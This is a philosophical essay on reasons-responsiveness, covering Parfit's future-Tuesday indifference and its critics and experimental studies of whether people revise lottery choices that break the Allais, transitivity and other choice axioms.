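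A person can endorse an inability whether or not it depends on reasons. According to the usual account of the hearing, Luther said he would recant if Scripture or plain reason convinced him that he was wrong. If he meant it, a good enough argument would have removed his inability to recant. Frankfurt also described a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. She decides to do it, but when the moment comes she finds that she can't, even though she hasn't changed her mind about the arguments. If she accepts this limit as her own, it is a case of volitional necessity, and her love has overridden her stated reasons.

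Frankfurt did not regard such limits as defects. He thought that love need not rest on a prior judgement about what is valuable, and that a person who could bring himself to do anything would have no definite character. Susan Wolf defended a related view about freedom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, someone who sees what is right and cannot help doing it is no less free than she would be if she could also act irrationally. But Wolf thought it unreasonable to blame a person who does wrong and could not have done what reason required.

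On Wolf's approach, the important question about the mother's inability is whether keeping the child is in fact right. Her endorsement cannot settle that, because a bigot may be just as unable to share a table with his neighbour and just as content to be that way. Her endorsement does help to predict whether she will try to change. Fred would probably accept a treatment that removed his fear, but the mother would refuse one that weakened her love for the child, even if it would let her do what she had judged best.

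### Three ways of responding

When someone shows an agent that one of its values conflicts with its stated reasons, the agent may fail to see the reason, see it without being moved, or see it and be moved. These are responses to a particular reason, so one person can show all three on different subjects.

Todd and Tognazzini give an extreme example of failing to see a reason. Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain would be a reason not to slap them, but for some unexplained cause he cannot see that this victim's pain is a reason. His mechanism is otherwise regularly receptive and weakly reactive, so on Fischer and Ravizza's theory he would be responsible for the slap. Todd and Tognazzini object that it is unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised. They would also require that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually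 present.

Todd and Tognazzini also considered whether anyone who can see one reason of a certain type must be able to see the others. If a friend admits that he should not have broken a promise to Jim but says he cannot see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, he is probably just being obstinate. They found this idea appealing, but it does not save the theory, because a person might be blind to a whole type of reason, such as everyone's pain.

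The one-mile altruist resembles Tony, except that distance seems to explain why he misses the reason. If he has never thought about people beyond the mile, telling him about one family there may make him see the reason, and whether he then sends money will depend on his reactivity. If he is unable to see it, he will listen and give as before, and repeating the argument will not help. Strictly speaking, his disposition has not then persisted, because he has not understood the conflict. Being receptive means recognising reasons that exist, so nobody can call the Tuesday man unreceptive without first deciding whether he has any reason to care about pain on a future Tuesday.

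Fred recognizes the reason but does not act on it, and the same is true of the smoker most evenings. We should expect such people to agree at once when someone points out the conflict, and perhaps to explain it better than their critic does. The disposition persists, and another argument will not change it, although a larger incentive or some practical help might. Fred needs a much stronger incentive than the smoker does. She goes without cigarettes on long flights and in front of her children, while he leaves his house only for something as serious as a fire.

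If the agent recognizes the reason and responds to it, we should expect the conflict to end, but the disposition may remain. Suppose a teacher says that marks should depend only on the quality of the work, and a colleague shows her that she has been giving extra marks to pupils who try hard. If she is responsive, she may stop giving the extra marks, or she may decide that effort deserves some credit and change her stated rule.

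A person can also change too easily. The generous man whose clever friend talks him out of his generosity reacts to what he hears, but he has mistaken a bad argument for a good reason, which is a failure of receptivity. Counting how often people change after criticism would therefore not distinguish gullible people from reasonable ones.

A fully responsive agent keeps a value only as long as it finds the reasons for that value good. If it cares about honesty and later becomes convinced that the case for honesty is worthless, it will stop caring. An unresponsive agent keeps its values whatever their merit. If a man cannot bring himself to lie, nobody will talk him into fraud, but nobody will talk a similarly unresponsive bigot out of his prejudice either. Whether unresponsiveness is good therefore depends on which values the agent started with.

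To tell the two kinds of agent apart, we have to change their reasons, because both kinds may resist a bad argument. Suppose a woman has promised to water her neighbour's garden, and she keeps her word even after a friend presents an ingenious argument that promises don't bind anyone. She says she is doing it for the neighbour's sake. Then the neighbour comes home early and tells her she no longer needs to come. If she stops, her explanation was probably true, but if she turns up to water the garden the next evening, she was doing it out of habit.

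## Is indifference to future Tuesdays in conflict with the agent's own reasons?

Parfit designed the Tuesday man so that nobody could change his mind by correcting his beliefs. The man is a hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He knows how much an operation on a Tuesday will hurt, that he will be the patient, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He has no superstition about the day, and Parfit calls his indifference "a bare fact". But during a Tuesday, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him.

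Parfit judged this pattern of concern irrational, because the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Whether the man also goes against any of his own reasons is a separate question, and the answer depends on small details of his psychology.

### An arbitrary line

Parfit criticised how the Tuesday man ranks two pains when he already knows which will be worse. Parfit did not think that people can be irrational in what they find painful. He loved cold showers, which others hate, and many people can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind similar-sounding squeaks.

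In the comments on an earlier post, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), a reader asked Chappell whether indifference to future Tuesdays could be a matter of taste. Chappell replied that a taste concerns what an experience is like for someone, whereas a preference is a ranking that the person endorses on reflection. Nobody can fault a man for liking chocolate more than vanilla, but if he likes chocolate more and still prefers to get vanilla, we would want to know why.

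Most people mind a distant pain less than a near one, and their concern fades gradually with distance. Parfit allowed that this might be defensible. To show what is wrong with the Tuesday man, Parfit invented someone who cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks in eleven months, because at half weight the three weeks count as only one and a half. Parfit found it much harder to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it comes in week 53 rather than week 52. In both cases, concern drops because of when the pain comes, at a cutoff that corresponds to no difference in the pain itself.

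Chappell describes the fault as a failure to treat like cases alike, and suggests that the man's desires would be more coherent if he cared about Tuesdays as he does about other days. If so, he could discover the flaw by examining his own desires, much as Smith thought people could. Another reader objected that the argument proves too much. If extending concern from six days of the week to seven makes it more coherent, so should extending it from oneself to everyone, from people to all organisms, and from happiness to every other emotion. The most unified preference would rank all outcomes equally. Chappell answered that only some distinctions matter. There are reasons to prefer happiness to misery, but it is very doubtful that there are any to prefer Tuesday pains to other pains.

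Chappell's answer is sensible, but it means that the man cannot find the flaw only by looking for untidiness in his desires. He first has to agree that Tuesdays make no difference. He might commit himself to this by accident. Suppose he turns down a Thursday operation for a milder one on Friday and explains that Thursday's would have hurt more. That reason applies to Tuesdays too, and he has stated it himself. He can escape the conflict by adding that Thursday is not a Tuesday. Everyone else would find this ridiculous, but it would accurately describe what moves him.

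### Monday's ranking and Tuesday's ranking

A different kind of conflict appears as Parfit's man goes through the week. Suppose he must suffer either a pain of 10 on Tuesday or a pain of 1 on Wednesday.

| When he ranks them | Pain of 10 on Tuesday | Pain of 1 on Wednesday | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | counts as 0 | counts as 1 | the Tuesday operation |
| Tuesday | counts as 10 | counts as 1 | the Wednesday operation |

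His indifference is time-relative, meaning that it ends when Tuesday comes. His ranking reverses overnight although he has learned nothing new, and a clinic could exploit this. On Monday it offers him the Tuesday slot if he takes an injection that causes a pain of 0.5. He accepts, since 0.5 is less than the 1 he expects on Wednesday. On Tuesday morning it offers to move him to Wednesday if he accepts an immediate pain of 5. He agrees, because 5 plus 1 is less than the 10 he now faces. He suffers 6.5 in total, when he could have booked Wednesday and suffered 1. Even on Monday he would have ranked this outcome below a simple Wednesday booking, because he would have ignored Tuesday's pain and counted the rest as 0.5 plus 1.

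If he sees the second offer coming, he can protect himself by booking Wednesday. Or he can pay the clinic on Monday to refuse any later change, so that his Tuesday self suffers the full 10, as his Monday self prefers. Street's paper, as summarised in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, described the stages of such a man as effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday one suffer and the Tuesday one trying to undo the plot. Chappell adds that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday, so we may start to wonder whether the earlier stages are wronging somebody.

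Still, the man never holds two conflicting preferences at the same moment, and a predictable change of preference need not be irrational. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, gives the example of someone who is liberal in youth and conservative in middle age. He suggests that this seems acceptable because the older person no longer endorses the younger one's politics. A change looks worse if the person endorses both conflicting rankings all along, each for its own time.

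We can apply this test to the Tuesday man by asking him on Monday what he thinks of how he will feel tomorrow. If he calls it a weekly lapse that he would cure if he could, he has rejected Tuesday's ranking, and on Tuesday he will presumably reject Monday's. He is then more like two people who disagree than one person who is inconsistent. But he may say that Monday's ranking is right for Mondays and Tuesday's is right for Tuesdays. In that case he approves of both rankings while knowing that acting on either will frustrate the other, and we can fairly tell him that he is undermining his own aims.

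### Whether Tuesday's pain gives him a reason on Monday

On Tuesday the man will want the pain to stop, so even a Humean will say that he will then have a reason to stop it. If that reason already applies to him on Monday, he acts against his own reasons by booking the operation.

Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, examines this question on the assumption that reasons come from what people desire or care about, which he calls subjectivism. In his example, a young hiker jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. Warned that he could spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, he says he couldn't care less. Most subjectivists, including Street, have held that only a person's present desires can give him reasons, apart from reasons to take the means to what he wants. On that view, the hiker has no reason to be careful unless caution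 serves something else he wants now, and the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays has no reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's pain.

The philosopher David Sobel disagrees. His transfer principle holds that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. Sobel compares this with a principle subjectivists already accept, that people have reason to take the means to their ends. He says both principles only direct an existing concern to where it can be effective. Under the transfer principle, the man's Tuesday reason to avoid a pain of 10 is already a reason on Monday, and it easily outweighs his reason to avoid the pain of 1.

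Shemmer thinks Sobel assumes what he needed to prove. Sobel says that following the principle serves the agent's concerns, but the dispute is about whether future concerns count yet. The later self is the same person, but that doesn't show that his concerns count now. A man's birthday in ten years will be his own, and he has no reason to celebrate it today. The principle also has odd results. Someone who expects to lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money would have to start helping that future self get rich, even if he sees no attraction in such a life.

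Shemmer holds that future reasons count now only sometimes. People are often mistaken about what they care about, so they can have good reason to adopt stable policies about the future and to follow them even when they feel differently. How much stability is justified varies between people and occasions.

This lets a critic argue with Parfit's man without appealing to a standard he rejects. Every Tuesday he has found that he does care about Tuesday pain. If his indifference on Monday misleads him about what he cares about, a fixed policy of ignoring it would serve his real concerns. But Parfit stipulated that the indifference is real, and in that case it is hard to see what in the man's Monday outlook would support the policy. The hiker is easier to persuade, since a young man who says he doesn't care about ending up in a wheelchair probably hasn't thought about it for long.

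### Street's calm man and Chappell's reply

Street's main defence concerned a different man, whose indifference is tenseless, meaning he has it every day, including Tuesdays. When the surgeon cuts on Tuesday, this man feels the pain but remains indifferent to it. Street argued that once we picture him in detail, he no longer looks clearly irrational, because he reaches a kind of calm and doesn't suffer from the pain in the ordinary way. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the searing pain of hot coals. Because he gives Tuesday pain no weight on either Monday or Tuesday, his ranking never reverses, and he would turn down the clinic's offer to move him.

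Street's man is coherent, but he differs from the man Parfit described, who cares about his pain in the normal way all through Tuesday. Someone who finds Street's man sane can still agree with Parfit about the man in Parfit's example.

Chappell also doubts that Street's man, whom he calls Indy, cares about the calendar itself. Suppose Indy's constitution follows a weekly cycle, so that pain doesn't trouble him one day in seven. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that he had stopped caring about pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. His preference would then follow a change in what pain is like for him. Similarly, a patient who books his operation for the day when the anaesthetist is in doesn't have a strange attitude to weekdays.

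Chappell therefore proposes a third version, in which the man's psychology is the same all week and his indifference depends on the concept "Tuesday". If he mistakes a Tuesday for another day, pain feels as agonising to him as it ever does. Chappell offers him a choice involving an experience machine, a device that can give a person any experience. He can have intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will convince him at the time that it is Wednesday, should that be necessary to make the suffering complete.

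Chappell thinks Street faces a dilemma when Indy must choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on another day. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and he only seemed indifferent because he usually has none. If he chooses the intense suffering, he is truly indifferent to Tuesdays, but he has lost the calm that made him look reasonable.

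Chappell is right that Indy seemed sane because readers thought his choice did him no harm, and in the machine it does him great harm. But Street can accept the second half of the dilemma, because on her theory this man's values can give him reason to choose the machine on Tuesday. Chappell concludes that genuine Future-Tuesday Indifference seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever. Many people judging the man share that intuition, but he need not share it himself.

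The man in the machine will want the pain to stop, which looks like a reason of his own against his choice, but his protest depends on a false belief about what day it is. On Monday he can say that he would withdraw the protest if he knew the date, and followers of Hume have always discounted desires that rest on false beliefs. Sobel would probably reject this defence, because he counts disliking a pain as a kind of desire, and the man dislikes the pain whatever he believes about the date. If Sobel's transfer principle were sound, the man would have a reason to choose Wednesday. Without that principle, his choice is terrible but does not conflict with his own reasons.

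### Pain that patients do not mind

Pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows brain damage, suggests that something like the indifference of Street's man does occur, hard as it is to imagine being in severe pain and not wanting it to stop. People with the condition report that they are in pain but seem not to mind it. *Passé Pains* mentions Schilder and Stengel's description of a patient who said "Oh, pain, that hurts" and winced only slightly.

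Philosophers disagree about what these patients feel. Nikola Grahek held that they feel pain without its unpleasantness, which would make their indifference easy to understand. *Passé Pains* finds this reading somewhat appealing but points out that it fits badly with the patients' words and wincing, which both suggest that the pain is unpleasant. Colin Klein has argued that the patients lack a more general capacity to care about their own bodies.

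The disagreement matters for the Tuesday man. If Grahek is right, asymbolia makes Indy easier to believe in, but not a man who is indifferent to suffering. If the pain is still unpleasant, people can be indifferent to something that feels bad, which is closer to Chappell's third version. *The Pleasure Problem and the Spriggean Solution* begins from the intuition that a cool drink on a hot day is good for the drinker just because of how it feels. If the same reasoning applies to pain, an experience that still feels bad is bad for the patient even if he doesn't mind it. Philosophers who think that pain is bad only because people dislike it would deny this.

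These patients don't contradict themselves on either reading. A man who says that something hurts, but doesn't claim that this gives him any reason to avoid it, has stated no reason that his calmness could conflict with. He may still be in danger, because pain normally makes people pull away from what is injuring them, but that is a reason for others to look after him. Asymbolia shows at most that a person could be as calm about pain as Street supposed. It doesn't explain why anyone would be calm about it only on Tuesdays.

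### Preferring that pain be over

Almost everybody has an attitude to time like the Tuesday man's. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (Phillips 2021) quotes a case from Parfit in which a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before, because the staff give patients a drug that makes them forget their painful operations. His nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but she cannot remember which. Most people in his position would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, because it would be over, even though their lives would then contain more pain in total.

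Philosophers call this future-bias, and many consider it obviously rational. But it produces reversals like the Tuesday man's. On Monday, when both operations would be in the future, the same patient would prefer the short one. The reversal usually seems harmless because nobody can act on a preference about the past. Dougherty found that it can do harm if the patient is also risk-averse, meaning willing to accept slightly more expected pain to narrow the gap between a good outcome and a bad one. People who buy fire insurance make a similar trade with money.

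A patient learns on Monday that she is equally likely to have an early or a late course of surgery. The early course is four hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course is three hours on Thursday. A drug will stop her remembering whether she had surgery on Tuesday. On Monday she can take a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday she can take a second pill that adds 30 minutes to the early course and takes 30 off the late one.

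| Course | Total pain with no pills | With Monday's pill | With both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 hours | 4 hours 31 minutes | 5 hours 1 minute |
| Late | 3 hours | 3 hours 31 minutes | 3 hours 1 minute |

Monday's pill narrows the gap between the two courses from two hours to one but adds one minute to her expected pain, and she thinks it is worth taking. By Wednesday she cares only about the pain still to come, which is 31 minutes on the early course and 3 hours 31 minutes on the late one. The second pill changes these to 1 hour 1 minute and 3 hours 1 minute. This narrows the gap from three hours to two without changing her expected pain, so she takes it. Now she is certain to suffer one minute more than if she had taken neither pill, for no benefit. If she had still counted Tuesday's pain on Wednesday, she would have seen that the second pill widens the gap again, and she would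 have refused it.

Unlike the Tuesday man with his clinic, she can't avoid a bad result by foreseeing the second offer. On each day she prefers to take that day's pill whether or not she takes the other one, but on both days she would rather take neither pill than both. Her Monday and Wednesday selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each act on their own preferences and reach a result that both like less than one they could have had.

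Dougherty's critic can therefore use the patient's own preferences alone to show her that she has lost out. But the argument leaves open what she should give up. She could conclude that future-bias is irrational, as Dougherty does with some hesitation, or that her aversion to risk is, or that only the combination is. She could also say that she has done nothing irrational and merely lacks a way to bind herself on Monday to refuse Wednesday's pill.

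In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) offers a second argument, which doesn't depend on risk. In the example, Victoria regards five hours of past pain or pleasure as equal to one hour in the future. She goes to a restaurant that asks guests to pay what the meal is worth to them. Beforehand she values fifty minutes of eating at $50, but once the pleasure is past, she leaves only $10. She also decides that her fair share of clearing litter from a riverbank is five unpleasant hours. Once she has done them, they count for no more than one future hour, so she goes back to work, and she would need to do twenty-five hours to satisfy herself.

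In practice people do not behave like Victoria. They decide what a meal is worth to them and value it the same after they have eaten, and Dougherty argues that this commits them to giving up future-bias. Suppose someone is indifferent between keeping a dollar and having a minute of pleasure, whether that minute is past or future. If her preferences are transitive, she must also be indifferent between the past minute and the future minute, but a future-biased person is not. A future-biased person might reply that she is more confident that it is reasonable to feel relieved when pain is over than she is in any premise of the argument. Dougherty accepts that no single argument is likely to move her and hopes that several together will. He cites others from David Brink, who points out that people are not future-biased about disgrace or about the pains of faraway strangers.

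Phillips argues that future-biased preferences can't be rationally assessed, so both sides are wrong to argue over whether they are rational. On her view, a preference can be assessed only if the person could in principle picture both alternatives well enough to see how much each is worth to her. Nobody can do this for a preference between sitting on a round square and standing on a round triangle, so it makes no sense to call that preference rational or irrational. For pains, she thinks, a person must be able to picture each one from the inside, as something she undergoes, and the picture must include every fact that bears on the preference. This is difficult for a past pain, since picturing a pain from the inside means picturing it as happening, and it is unclear how the picture could also show that the pain is over.

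A similar doubt is unlikely to protect the Tuesday man, because Parfit's case against him never depended on what he could imagine. A pain does not feel like a Tuesday any more than it feels past, but he can at least imagine being in pain on a Tuesday by picturing a calendar in the operating theatre. Phillips's view also does little to help Dougherty's patient. Even if nobody can assess her wish that the pain be over, she has taken two pills that she prefers, on both days, not to have taken.

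### Whose reasons the indifference breaks

The time-relative man is the only Tuesday man whose own words a critic can use against him. Each Tuesday he says that the pain matters, and each Monday he knows he will say so the next day. His indifference conflicts with his own reasons if he approves of both Monday's indifference and Tuesday's concern, or if he accepts that he should act as one person over the week. If neither is true, his critic has to bring in a principle such as Sobel's, which he can reject.

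Street's calm man and Chappell's man in the machine never say anything like this. The critic may not even object to the calm man's choice after understanding that the man will not suffer. The man in the machine will suffer horribly. If he is making a mistake, it is because agony gives people a reason to avoid it whether or not they agree, as Parfit believed. The man will not supply that premise himself, however long the critic questions him.

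The ordinary patient who hopes that her operation is over may be in a worse position than either of them. She generally values a meal as much after eating it as she did before, accepts that preferences should be transitive, and thinks of herself as one person with a past and a future. Dougherty's argument relies only on things she already believes, and if he is right, she cannot keep all of them and her relief as well.

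## What do people do when shown that their choices conflict with their reasons?

Dougherty's patient is imaginary, but since the 1950s economists and psychologists have put real people in a similar position. They find a rule that someone accepts, offer her choices that tempt her to break it, point out that she has broken it, and record what she does next. Most of these experiments use lotteries, because everyone can see the prizes and the chances. The rules are general requirements of consistent choice, called choice axioms. Under transitivity, for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

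### The Allais choices

In May 1952, at a symposium in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to make two choices. Savage later printed a version in dollars in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, with nothing otherwise.

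Many people, including Savage, take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of the larger prize in the second. Each choice looks sensible by itself. In the first, even a 1% risk of getting nothing seems too much when they could be rich for certain. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, and a 10% chance hardly differs from an 11% chance, so they go for the larger prize.

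Together, however, the two choices violate the independence axiom. If someone prefers one lottery to another, this axiom requires her to keep that preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. Savage's own theory of rational choice included a similar rule, the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any outcome their options share. He saw the conflict when he imagined each option as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

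| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, certain prize | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, gamble | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice, 11% chance | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice, 10% chance | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so someone who takes the certain prize in the first should also take the 11% chance in the second.

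Algebra gives the same result whatever the person thinks the money is worth. Write *u*(*x*) for the value she puts on receiving *x*, and suppose that she picks the option with the higher average value, weighted by the chances. If she takes the certain prize, then

*u*(500,000) > 0.10 *u*(2,500,000) + 0.89 *u*(500,000) + 0.01 *u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*(500,000) > 0.10 *u*(2,500,000) + 0.01 *u*(0).

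If she takes the 10% chance in the second choice, the same kind of subtraction gives the reverse of this inequality. No set of values satisfies both inequalities, so neither caution nor having little use for a second million can explain her pair of choices.

After looking at the tickets, Savage still wanted the certain prize, so he switched to the 11% chance in the second choice. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes him as saying, "I have corrected an error." He granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense.

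The tickets did not determine which choice Savage should change. He could have become just as consistent by taking the gamble in the first choice, or he could have given up the principle. Allais thought the original pair of choices was reasonable and the principle was at fault. Drawing ticket 1 and getting nothing is much worse for someone who could have had $500,000 for certain than for someone who was likely to get nothing anyway, and considering each column of the table separately hides this difference. Savage was also an unusual subject because he had a theory to defend.

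### Early attempts to persuade people

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tested several axioms on business executives. According to Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball's *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), the executives made their choices, read arguments for and against five principles, and discussed them with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. He then let them revise their choices. Most of the choices were consistent with the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had nudged the executives, perhaps unintentionally, towards the answers he favoured.

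Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. In 1974 they gave 29 subjects a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money, showed each subject an argument against his or her choices, and asked them to choose again. Few changed their answers, and most of those who had broken Savage's principle kept breaking it. In a second experiment, subjects read the arguments on both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle more convincing, yet in the Allais problem a majority chose as the principle requires. Similarly, when MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked people to rate twenty rules of choice in 1979, their subjects' choices often contradicted their own ratings.

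These studies were small, and most did not pay subjects for choosing well. They also left it unclear whether the subjects had accepted the axiom. If some had not, their choices, like the Tuesday man's, conflicted only with someone else's standard.

### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore began by asking which rules people wanted to follow. They showed 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, a series of rules as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, a subject decided whether to let the rule choose for her or to choose for herself. They paid each subject for one of her decisions, drawn at random. If she had accepted a rule in that decision, she played the lottery that followed from it, so accepting a rule she disagreed with could cost her money.

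The subjects saw six standard axioms. Four of them have not come up yet:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A again when C is no longer on offer.
- Stochastic dominance requires her to take a lottery that gives a better chance of exceeding any given sum.
- Branch independence concerns two lotteries with a part in common, and requires her preference to stay the same when a different common part replaces it.
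- Consistency requires her to make the same choice each time she meets the same pair.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of each axiom as a control. The reversed version of transitivity, for example, would pick C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. If subjects were just agreeing with the experimenters or avoiding the effort of choosing, they would accept the reversed axioms too. They accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

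Next the subjects made 33 lottery choices, picked because people tend to break the axioms in them. Finally each subject saw every conflict between her choices and the rules she had accepted. For example, she might have accepted independence of irrelevant alternatives, then chosen a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but switched to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery was removed. The screen showed the rule next to both choices and explained that following the rule would have led to a different choice. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Her revised decisions could also count for payment.

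| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
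| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the few remaining cases, subjects changed something but were still inconsistent, or changed both the rule and the choices. Overall, subjects most often changed the disposition and fairly rarely gave up the stated reason. When they made their rules and choices agree, they kept the axiom 79% of the time but a reversed rule only 36% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by the subjects' own standards, but they do not claim that all of them are.

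The 37% who left the conflict alone are harder to interpret. Some may have been tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40% at their last, though that difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where rejecting a rule cost a dollar, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which is unlikely to be chance. Others may not have followed the explanation. Subjects left about half of their conflicts with stochastic dominance unresolved, even though 90% accepted it, more than any other axiom. If they did not understand the conflict, we can learn little from their unchanged choices.

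Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the study online with 500 people, using only the independence axiom and its reversal, and the difference between the two largely disappeared. Subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and did so just as often for the reversed rule. They also answered short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% against 30%). If people corrected their choices because they found the axiom convincing, we might expect the better reasoners to favor it more. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the corrections came from deference to the rule.

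### Corrections that partly wear off

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 students at Cornell University to imagine investing for retirement. They presented the same options in different forms, without stating any axiom, so that students could see the conflict for themselves. One screen might show a gamble in two stages, with a 50% chance of going on to a second 50% chance, and another might show it as a single 25% chance. When a student's answers differed, the experimenters showed the two screens together and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the choices should be the same.

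The experimenters also asked about pairs of choices that already matched, to find out how often people change an answer just because someone questions it. The 237 students who came back for a second session changed their choices to agree in 46.0% of the conflicting pairs, but changed only 1.9% of the matching pairs. Over the two sessions, the share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The choices were hypothetical, and students could perhaps guess what the experimenters hoped to see, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the question alone caused the changes.

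The second session, held two to four weeks after the first, gives the best evidence in this literature about whether a correction lasts. Benjamin and colleagues counted circular choices, in which a student preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Each student could produce up to three of these. The average fell from 1.1 at the start of the first session to 0.1 at the end. It was 0.8 when the students returned and 0.2 after another round of revision.

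Most of the intransitive choices had come back. The students had learned something, since they made fewer at the start of the second session than at the start of the first. Most of them faced different sums of money, so they could not just repeat their old answers. But they had corrected their choices far more thoroughly than they had changed their tendency to choose intransitively. The first session alone would have given the experimenters good reason to think that the tendency had almost gone.

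When students declined to change a conflicting pair of choices, they most often redescribed the case, saying that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices (56.8%). About a quarter said that some of the options were equally good. When students did revise, 45.7% said they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. This last answer suggests that the procedure may have created some of the preferences behind the revised choices, which is a problem for treating those choices as the person's true preferences.

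One kind of conflict did not decline. Students chose between a cautious and a risky investment at the age of fifty, sometimes as part of a plan in which they had earlier turned down a safe portfolio, and sometimes without having had that option. About 14% of the possible conflicts occurred at the start and about 14% at the end. Perhaps students kept comparing their options with the safe portfolio they had turned down. Benjamin and colleagues tested one theory of this kind, which predicted that turning down the portfolio would make students bolder, but roughly equal numbers became bolder and more cautious.

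### Hearing the case for breaking the rule

Unlike Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, a German experiment with 147 subjects and real money gave some subjects an argument for breaking an axiom. In this modern version of Slovic and Tversky's test, subjects who had broken the sure-thing principle read an argument for Savage's position, and those who had kept to it read an argument for Allais's. Then they chose again.

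The arguments barely changed the overall rate of violation, which stayed at about 41%, but many people switched. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 switched to following it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 switched to breaking it, 31 of them in the pattern that Allais defended. Before the arguments, people had broken the principle about equally often in each of the two possible directions. Afterwards, 50 broke it in Allais's direction and only 11 in the other, which nobody had defended.

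More than half of the subjects who read Savage's argument gave up their original choices, a higher rate of correction than Nielsen and Rehbeck found for the independence axiom. However, more than a third of those who already agreed with Savage changed sides after reading a paragraph against his view. If only the first group had taken part, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence that violations are mistakes.

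Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design in several ways that made it easier to reject an axiom. They left out the absurd reversed rules, next to which any sensible rule looks good, and they called an axiom a "choice assistant". They also let every subject revise, whether or not she had accepted the axiom or broken it. And they picked lotteries in which a person might have a reason to break the rule, such as this pair:

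| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first dominates the second. But if the last column comes up, someone who took the first gets nothing, when she could have had €30 from the second. If she particularly hates missing out on large sums, she may prefer the second.

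In the main part of the study, 237 subjects considered four axioms each. Depending on the axiom, between 40% and 83% accepted it, well below the rates in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and changing her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of cases fell clearly into one of these two classes, and roughly 70% of those were intentional.

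Regret probably does not explain most of these violations. Another 112 subjects saw the lotteries in a plainer format that did not show what the other lottery would have paid on the same draw. If people had broken transitivity to avoid regret, they should have broken it less often when they could not make that comparison. Instead, the share of subjects who broke it rose from 28% to 45%, and most of the clear violations were still intentional. Nobody broke dominance in this format, perhaps because it makes the better lottery easy to spot. Herweg and colleagues therefore show that many people stand by their violations, but they do not establish what reason people have for doing so.

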